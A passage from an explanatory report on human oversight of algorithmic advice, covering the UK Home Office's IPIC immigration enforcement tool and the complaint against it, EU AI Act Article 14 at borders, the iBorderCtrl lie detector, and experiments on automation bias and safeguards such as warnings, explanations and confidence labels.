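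Osorio's complaint also alleges that the police department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. If that is true and the detective relied on the match alone, a written safeguard much like DHS's did not prevent the wrong man from going to jail.

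## The UK Home Office tool that recommends immigration enforcement cases

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, also gives a written assurance that staff make the decisions and its software only advises them. The software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), searches immigration records for people who may be due for enforcement action and recommends what officials should consider next. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation, and rejecting one takes more work. The extra work could lead caseworkers to accept more recommendations even if their trust in the tool and confidence in themselves stayed the same.

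### From immigration records to a recommendation

Most of what is public about IPIC comes from freedom of information requests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also settles disputes over such requests. Its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office's description of the tool.

IPIC uses "business rules" to include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. The Home Office keeps the real rules secret, but a hypothetical rule might include everyone whose visa expired more than a year ago, exclude anyone with an appeal pending, and recommend that a caseworker consider removal. The software applies each rule to the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the caseworker receives a list in order of priority.

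The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the internal documents. According to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, managers have ten filters, including location and nationality. The input data include names, dates of birth and details of past detention, and may also cover health, ethnic origin, criminal convictions and links to people who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. The recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure, refusal of services and referral to other government departments.

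The Home Office disputes part of this. It told the ICO that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on immigration bail, and that staff do not use it to set bail conditions or order removals. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* points out that training materials mention bail conditions, "returns" (the official term for removals) and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which allows EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit to stay. The ICO accepted the Home Office's position that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next.

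The two accounts differ less than they seem to. A recommendation to consider someone for removal sends their case to an official who can start the process, although it is not itself a removal order. The Home Office also told the ICO that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate", which is a judgement about the person as well as about which cases to handle first. It argued that the rules should stay secret because migrants could use them to make their cases extremely low priority and so escape enforcement. If that is true, a person's place on the list can affect whether they face enforcement.

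### Why a rule-based tool raises the same problem

The Home Office says that IPIC is not trained, does no profiling and makes no decisions. Staff may reject its recommendations, and are encouraged to do so when an action is not appropriate. They have no targets for how many to accept. After accepting a recommendation, they must enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens.

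Going by this description, many people would not call IPIC artificial intelligence, but a caseworker can still trust its advice too much or too little. The inspector at Champlain could do the same with an alert that involved no AI.

Fixed rules change the kind of mistake to expect. A face recognition network may fail on one photograph and succeed on a similar one, whereas a badly written rule makes the same mistake in every case that fits it. If the invented rule above left out the exclusion for pending appeals, it would wrongly recommend everyone with an appeal. A caseworker who noticed the pattern could reject all of those cases with good reason, but one who saw only a few of them over several weeks might never notice it.

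Even a correct rule gives wrong recommendations when the records are wrong. Privacy International mentions thousands of earlier cases in which Home Office records listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. A caseworker who checks a recommendation only against the record that triggered it will find that the two agree, even when the record is wrong.

### Two paths through the same screen

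The disclosed user manuals, though partly redacted, describe how a caseworker responds to a recommendation on returns. The caseworker can accept it by clicking a button and confirming the choice, but has to tick reasons and write an explanation to reject it.

Privacy International also found that caseworkers have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, and it regards both differences as "design nudges" towards accepting. The argument about the time limit is weaker, because caseworkers who know that a rejection can be undone may feel freer to reject. The shorter limit on acceptances may also exist because somebody is about to act on them. Still, a wrong acceptance is more likely than a wrong rejection to lead to someone's detention, so it is odd to give caseworkers less time to correct it.

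The extra work of rejecting a recommendation is a more serious concern. A caseworker with a backlog has to consider their own time as well as how likely each error is and how much harm it does.

Suppose a caseworker would give up 20 minutes to avoid accepting a wrong recommendation, and the same to avoid rejecting a right one. Let *q* be the caseworker's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. If accepting and rejecting take equal effort, the caseworker should reject whenever *q* is above 50%. If rejecting takes eight minutes longer, it is worthwhile only when 20*q* is greater than 20(1 − *q*) + 8, or when *q* is above 70%. The caseworker would therefore accept a recommendation they thought was 60% likely to be wrong.

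The effect on checking may be larger. Suppose the caseworker knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that a 1.5-minute check always reveals whether a recommendation is wrong. Without the form, the average benefit of a check is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, which is more than the time it takes. With the form, each error found also takes eight minutes to report, so the average benefit falls to 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 minutes, and the caseworker does better by not checking. Out of 1,000 recommendations, acceptances rise from 900 to 1,000, including all 100 that are wrong.

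In this example, the caseworker's trust in the tool has not changed, and neither has their confidence that they can spot its errors. Training on the tool's accuracy would not help, because the caseworker already knows how accurate it is. A survey of trust would not reveal a problem either.

Real caseworkers don't calculate like this, and many would check because they think it is their duty. The difference in effort may also be smaller than it looks on the screen, since accepting a recommendation creates work later, when someone enters the action in the main system. A tired caseworker might even reject cases to avoid that work. But if the office judges caseworkers by how many cases they move forward, they get credit for the later work but not for filling in the rejection form. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs". The Home Office says it sets no targets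 for acceptance. Both statements can be true, because a target for the number of cases handled could have a similar effect.

### The argument for asking why

Making people explain why they reject a recommendation can reveal a faulty rule. If 40 caseworkers reject the same kind of recommendation because the person has an appeal pending, whoever maintains the rule can add the missing exclusion. Having to fill in a form also discourages careless rejections. The inspector at Champlain, who reportedly thought the alert was discretionary, did not have to justify clearing it. In most of the face-matching experiments, people using a good aid would have done better if they had overruled it less often.

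The strength of these reasons depends on how good the recommendations are and which mistake is worse. A form that discourages rejection is useful when the advice is nearly always right and a wrong rejection does serious harm, as with the tuberculosis alert. With IPIC, a wrong rejection usually delays a case, which the software or another official may bring up again. A wrong acceptance can start the process of detaining or removing someone who has a right to stay. Judged by these harms, acceptances need an explanation more than rejections do.

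The Home Office could ask caseworkers for a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, which would keep the information about faulty rules and remove most of the imbalance. That would slow caseworkers down, and they might soon paste the same sentence into every acceptance. Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances would take less time, and a reviewer could compare each reason with the case file.

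### Which recommendations people accept

If caseworkers can challenge only some of the recommendations they doubt, it matters which ones they choose. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for what they call selective adherence, following advice more readily when it matches a group stereotype.

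In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or human experts, along with information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the experts'. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result, and participants were also more inclined to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts.

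The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who are much more like Home Office caseworkers. They did not favour the algorithm either, but this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination, because a scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about, or the effect in the second experiment may have been partly luck.

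Evidence of selective adherence appeared in only one of the two experiments that tested for it, and not in the one with professionals. The results on automation bias were more consistent. People did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, but they may still have deferred too much to both.

Selective adherence would be hard to detect in IPIC's records. A caseworker might reject a recommendation and write the explanation when the person seems respectable, but click "accept" when the person is of a nationality the caseworker associates with crime. The records would show a sensible reason for every rejection and no reason for any acceptance. Finding the bias would require comparing acceptance rates between nationalities for cases that were otherwise alike. Because managers can filter by nationality, a caseworker might also receive a list of people from only one country and have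 nobody else to compare them with.

### The complaint to the Information Commissioner

Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC on 18 August 2025. The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses in its quarterly reviews of whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. This tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag, and it recommends whether to keep the tag on or replace it with a device the person carries. Reviewers can accept or reject the recommendation but, according to Privacy International, have no wider discretion. They are even less involved in the score, which Privacy International argues amounts to a decision made by software alone.

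Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* makes several legal claims about privacy, including that the Home Office told migrants too little, collected too much data and reused it for new purposes. The claim most relevant to trust and reliance is that human review is inadequate, because guidance to caseworkers is inconsistent and the design encourages them to accept the tools' recommendations. Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through both tools, or at least make them comply with the law.

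The ICO had already accepted in its 2024 decision that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but that case was about whether the Home Office could withhold documents. To decide the complaint, the ICO would have to look at how caseworkers use the tool, since their right to reject its recommendations has little effect if they don't have time to use it.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was investigating. In August 2026, a year after the complaint, Privacy International's account of it still gave no outcome. The ICO received nearly 40,000 complaints in 2025, and since February 2026 it has ranked complaints by the potential harm of the practice, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*. Critics say it files complaints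 about less harmful practices without investigating them. The ICO gives complaints higher priority when the practice affects vulnerable people or many people, so this one should rank high.

The Open Rights Group, another campaign group critical of the tool, included IPIC in a report on the Home Office's use of AI, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

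### Missing figures on acceptance and error

Home Office staff used the tagging tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, about 21 a day, and Privacy International estimates that the two tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people. Neither the Home Office's statements to the ICO nor Privacy International's accounts of the disclosed documents give the share of IPIC recommendations that caseworkers accept or the share that are wrong.

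Without an acceptance rate, nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether the extra work of rejecting a recommendation has any effect. Privacy International has shown only that the design could encourage rubber-stamping. The Home Office's assurance that staff are encouraged to reject recommendations is also untested.

An acceptance rate alone would not show whether caseworkers over-trust the tool. Suppose they accept 95% of its recommendations. If 96% of the recommendations are right, caseworkers may be rejecting every wrong one. If only 80% are right, they are accepting at least 15 wrong recommendations out of every 100 the tool makes.

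The Home Office checks IPIC once a year by taking a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. As described, this check tests the data and the rules but not what caseworkers do with the recommendations. The Home Office did not tell the ICO what the checks had found.

The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes errors in another Home Office system, a watchlist system called Helios that replaced an older one in October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record. Staff had no dedicated way to report mistakes, and inaccurate records led to people being held for extra checks. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents through a temporary system, and about 5,000 incorrect records had been removed. The error rate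 is unclear without the total number of records. The ICO reprimanded the Home Office for these failings. Although the case does not concern IPIC, it shows that errors can last a long time when staff who notice them have no easy way to report them.

To measure over-reliance on IPIC, the Home Office could have experienced caseworkers review a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations, then compare their conclusions with the original decisions. To test the effect of effort more directly, it could let half of its caseworkers, chosen at random, spend a few months rejecting recommendations without having to explain why in writing. If they rejected more recommendations and the reviewers agreed with most of the additional rejections, the requirement to explain had been causing caseworkers to accept bad advice.

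## EU rules on human oversight at borders and the safeguards that have been tested

The Home Office's assurance that staff may reject a recommendation is only its own policy, but the European Union has put a similar assurance into law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can oversee and overrule high-risk AI systems. However, much of the advice an officer receives at a passport desk probably falls outside the article, and experiments give only weak support for the safeguards an agency might adopt to comply.

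### What Article 14 requires

The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system, though the provider can leave some measures to the deployer, the agency that uses it. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the staff who oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
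- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The power to override advice has little effect if it takes too much effort to use, as it may for British caseworkers who have to explain every rejection. Article 14 requires an interface that lets people oversee the system effectively. It does not require rejecting advice to be as easy as accepting it, but a lawyer could argue that a form that makes rejection harder breaches the interface requirement.

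Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. Its duties on understanding and interpretation may reduce under-trust indirectly, because officers who understand what a system does well have more reason to accept its correct answers. The article's general aim is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an officer who wrongly dismisses a match can harm a genuine traveller. But none of the five points requires a good reason before an officer overrides the system.

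A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, for example from security camera footage. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The Sydney passport officers described earlier give a rough idea of what a second person adds. They accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs and rejected 6% of valid ones. If two such officers checked each match and made independent errors, both would confirm about 20 of 1,000 false matches, compared with 140 for a single officer. However, at least one of them would reject about 116 of 1,000 true matches, compared with 60 for a single officer. The rule would therefore greatly reduce over-reliance but nearly double under-reliance. In practice it would catch fewer false matches, because a lookalike who fools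 one officer is more likely to fool the other.

The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, so an agency cannot exempt itself. It removes only the second check, and the rest of Article 14 still applies.

### Which border tools count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act lists in Annex III. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples for borders, and its *Biometrics* gives examples for face and fingerprint recognition. The table applies their reasoning to tools an officer might use.

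| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that estimates whether a traveller is lying | Yes |
| Risk score used to refer a traveller for further checks | Yes |
| AI that assesses evidence in a visa or asylum application | Yes |
| Live face recognition that searches a database at a crossing | Yes |
| Comparison of a traveller with the photograph in their own passport | Probably not |
| Check that a passport's chip or photograph is genuine | Not when it only verifies a travel document |
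| Forecast of migration that identifies nobody | No |

The biometric category does not cover one-to-one passport checks because it excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, according to the wording reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The Commission's examples include a police officer comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on their identity card at a roadside check.

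The border category covers AI that detects, recognises or identifies people, but there is an exception for verifying travel documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act's recitals. The Commission's examples of this exception concern the document itself, such as its chip or ink, and do not mention comparing the holder's face with the photograph. That comparison is probably outside the category too, because it only confirms a claimed identity.

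If that reading is right, Article 14 does not cover the most common form of face-matching advice. Searching a database for the traveller's face would be high-risk, but it might not count as remote, and then the two-person rule would not apply. The Commission does not regard a camera at a stadium entrance as remote if people have to step in front of it to get in. By the same reasoning, a traveller who stops at a desk to be photographed is actively taking part. The rule would then mainly concern cameras that scan people as they walk through a hall.

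Under EU rules, software that looks for morphed photographs is high-risk when it helps decide a visa application but not when it only verifies a passport. Its classification can therefore depend more on its purpose than on the difficulty of its task. Border guards were right only 65% of the time when they looked for morphs in the experiment described earlier, so they may need just as much help judging the software's advice when they verify passports.

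The Home Office describes its tool as software with fixed rules, which would not count as AI in the Commission's examples. Such software becomes part of a high-risk system if it applies patterns found by AI to named travellers. These examples are guidance, not law, and the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

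### When the duties begin

Border agencies do not yet have to comply with the duties for systems listed in Annex III. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The EU's large databases have longer to comply. They include the Entry/Exit System, the Visa Information System and the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, which is designed to assess visa-exempt travellers against risk indicators. AI components that were in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030, according to a presentation by eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the databases. The presentation predates the amendment.

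*Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures* (Forti, 2024) describes long-standing errors in EU databases, including misspelt names and mistakes in converting names to the Latin alphabet. It also recommends training for migration staff, who may lack the knowledge to judge the systems' output.

### Calibrating trust in a lie detector

Article 14 assumes that a person can learn what a system does well and badly. A lie detector that the EU funded from 2016 to 2019 shows how hard that can be. It was part of iBorderCtrl, a project that ran trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. In *Borderline decisions?*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) explain how the detector worked.

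Before travelling, a traveller answered questions from an animated police officer in an online video interview. Neural networks looked for combinations of microexpressions, which are facial movements normally too slight for people to notice, and calculated the probability that the traveller was lying. The border guard received a risk estimate based partly on this result and made the final decision without having conducted the interview.

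The method assumes that lying causes stress or mental effort and that these show in the face. Psychologists disagree about this. Microexpressions may instead reveal suppressed emotions, which an honest but frightened traveller might also have, and people may express emotions differently across cultures. Minkin and Brandner point out that a disputed theory would matter less if the system were accurate enough.

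The published accuracy figures are 63% to 70% from a 2006 test of 39 people and 74.6% from a 2018 test of 30, mostly European men, although the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU. If each of the 30 people counts as one observation, the true accuracy for similar people could plausibly be from about 59% to 90%. Nobody has published the results of the border trials.

Human lie detection is also an unreliable standard. A 2006 meta-analysis found that untrained people were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Trained parole officers averaged 76.7% in a study from 2000. Minkin and Brandner use that figure to argue that the system does no better than experts, but the figure may not apply to border guards, who question strangers briefly.

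A guard who disagrees with the system therefore cannot know which of them is more likely to be right. Suppose half the travellers are lying and the guard's errors are independent of the system's. By the formula given earlier, a guard with 54% accuracy would be right in 29% of disagreements with a system that is 74.6% accurate, and should defer to it. A guard as accurate as the parole officers would be right in 77% of disagreements with a system that performs at chance, and should overrule it.

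Experience would not show guards whether the flags are accurate, either. A guard who questions flagged travellers harder will find more inconsistencies in their stories, which can make even random flags seem right. Honest travellers may also become nervous under questioning.

A guard can still decide how much to trust the system by considering how common lying is and what facts can be checked. Suppose 1% of travellers lie and the system is 74.6% accurate for both liars and honest people. Out of 10,000 travellers, it would flag about 75 liars and 2,515 honest people, so only 3% of flags would be right. If the system's accuracy at the border is unknown, the guard has no good reason to raise the estimated chance that a flagged traveller is lying even from 1% to 3%. A hotel booking, a travel record or a call to the traveller's host is better evidence because the guard can verify it.

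The Act lists "polygraphs or similar tools" for border control as high-risk but does not ban them. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour in secondary inspection and gives the officer a credibility indicator. This system closely resembles iBorderCtrl. A provider would have to enable officers to understand the tool's capacities and limitations. That would require a convincing test on the sorts of people who cross the border, which the published research on iBorderCtrl does not provide.

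### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to protect officers' judgement is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment about students at risk of dropping out. Of the 298 people who finished, 146 gave their own answer first and 152 saw the AI's prediction immediately.

Deciding first made over-reliance worse, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. People who decided first also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers did not measure under-reliance separately.

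Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's view. Another possibility is that trying a case alone showed people how hard it was and lowered their self-confidence. The experiment did not measure self-confidence.

Earlier studies mostly supported having people decide before they see the AI's advice. In a 2021 experiment, deciding first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. In a 2022 study, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, though they may have rejected correct advice as well as wrong advice. The radiologists were professionals working in their own field, so they resemble border officers more than online volunteers do. The newer result is also based on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for every participant. Deciding first may therefore help in some jobs, but an agency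 would need to run a trial before assuming that it does.

Participants who decided first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8 for the others. A 19% increase would matter at a desk where registering a traveller takes 70 seconds.

### Adding explanations

Half of the participants in the same experiment saw an explanation with each prediction. Each explanation highlighted the three facts about the student, such as grades or unpaid fees, that best supported the prediction. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or accepted its wrong predictions (over-reliance), and there is no evidence that they reduced under-reliance.

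This is unsurprising, because every explanation gave three reasons for the prediction and none against it, whether the prediction was right or wrong. An explanation that also gave the strongest evidence against the prediction might be more useful, but the experiment did not test one.

The explanations did affect how much people said they trusted the system. On a five-point scale, average trust among people who decided before seeing the prediction was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction at once, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. An agency that judged explanations by asking staff how much they trusted the system could misjudge how the explanations affect what staff do.

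*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

### Warning people that the AI can err

Warnings are the safeguard closest to Article 14's duty on awareness. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether a patient was ill. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of the same hard-looking type, with a 60/40 split of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

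The first experiment compared telling people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong with telling them that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of sample on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants received | Errors during the AI phase | Errors afterwards |
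|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | AI, no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Warnings reduced over-reliance in the first two experiments. The evidence from the first is weak, because the group told "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI phase, and did not do significantly better than the group told "80% correct". In the face-matching experiment described earlier, stating an accuracy figure had no detectable benefit.

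The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but this time it made no significant difference while people were using the AI. Pooling the two experiments gives error rates of about 24% with a warning and 32% without. If that is the true effect, a warning prevents about a quarter of these errors.

Vicente and Matute also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from carrying the AI's mistakes into their later work. People who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more errors afterwards than people who never had it, while those who had been warned did not. But warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly from each other either, so this experiment alone is weak evidence for the benefit.

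Knowing that the AI made mistakes did not stop participants from following its wrong advice. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the unwarned ones said they had noticed mistakes, yet both groups followed about a third of the wrong advice. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, against an actual 17%) but also followed wrong advice the most, so people can know roughly how often a system fails without recognising individual failures.

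The warnings did not noticeably increase under-reliance. In the first experiment, people in all three groups did about equally well when the AI was right. But the task was so easy that people without AI advice rarely made mistakes, so rejecting correct advice would have barely lowered their accuracy. Officers matching unfamiliar faces make far more errors on their own, so ignoring a good system would lower their accuracy more.

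### Telling people to stay sceptical

A stronger instruction can increase under-reliance. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments with 131 people. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures were real or generated by AI. Each participant did the task alone in one session and with simulated AI advice in another. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and then returned to 90%.

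Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI was good but could make errors. They also told one group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They measured performance with *d′*, which shows how well a person can tell two categories apart (0 means guessing). The AI's advice raised *d′* by 0.85 in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 in the other.

Correct advice helped the sceptical group slightly less, with an improvement of 1.4 compared with 1.5 in the other group. Wrong advice lowered *d′* by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction therefore slightly increased under-reliance and hardly reduced over-reliance. Only one of the four experiments, which used shapes in a laboratory, showed a benefit.

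The practical effect was tiny. Based on the published counts, the sceptical group was right 79.2% of the time with advice, and the other group 79.4%. The sceptical group accepted 44% of wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group. An instruction at the start of a session may be too weak to change much. Peters and Scharlau mention a 2024 study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance.

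The wording may also have contributed to the problem, because it presented human intuition as a useful indicator of the AI's errors. This encouraged people to trust their own judgement as well as distrust the AI. Participants working alone were much less accurate than the AI usually was, so this was poor advice for many of them. Trying to shape self-confidence can likewise fail if it gives people more confidence than their judgement deserves.

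### Showing confidence for each case

Unlike general warnings, an accurate confidence rating for each case could help an officer decide which advice to reject. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate ratings. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

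The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Its confidence label was accurate in eight cases, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The label was misleading in seven cases and "medium" in the other five.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with matching labels and by only 2 with misleading ones. The researchers measured over-reliance by dividing how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice by how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. A similar ratio for under-reliance, based on people whose first answer was wrong, was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. A ratio above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right choice, so people usually rejected right advice when the AI expressed low confidence in it.

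Matching labels therefore reduced both errors compared with misleading ones. The experiment cannot show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it, because every participant saw labels. It also used different puzzles for the two kinds of label, and some may have been harder than others.

The matching labels were also better than any real system could provide. In those eight cases, high confidence always went with a right answer, but a real system's answers rated at 90% confidence should still be wrong one time in ten. Across all 15 cases, the high and low labels correctly indicated whether the AI was right in only eight, little better than chance, and people still followed them. An agency that displays confidence ratings needs to check them on its own travellers and cameras, since a system tested on good photographs may produce ratings that are far too high for blurred ones. Even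 accurate ratings may not be enough, since similarity ratings did not help people catch more of the AI's errors when they matched faces.

### Checking whether oversight works

The mixed results make it hard to say what an agency must do to comply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that no clear standard yet exists for deciding whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias.

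What people say about a system is a poor guide to how they use it, so asking officers whether they know about automation bias would be the simplest test but a weak one. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of trust in AI. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then measured whether they relied on the AI less. In that study, reliance fell less than reported trust did.

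A better test would give officers cases with known answers, include wrong advice in some of them, and count both how often officers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Suppose an aid advises on 100 cases and is right in 90. An officer who rejects all its advice shows no automation bias but gets 90 cases wrong. A colleague who accepts three of the ten wrong answers and rejects five of the right ones makes eight mistakes. A test that measured only automation bias, the bias named in the Act, would rate the first officer more highly.
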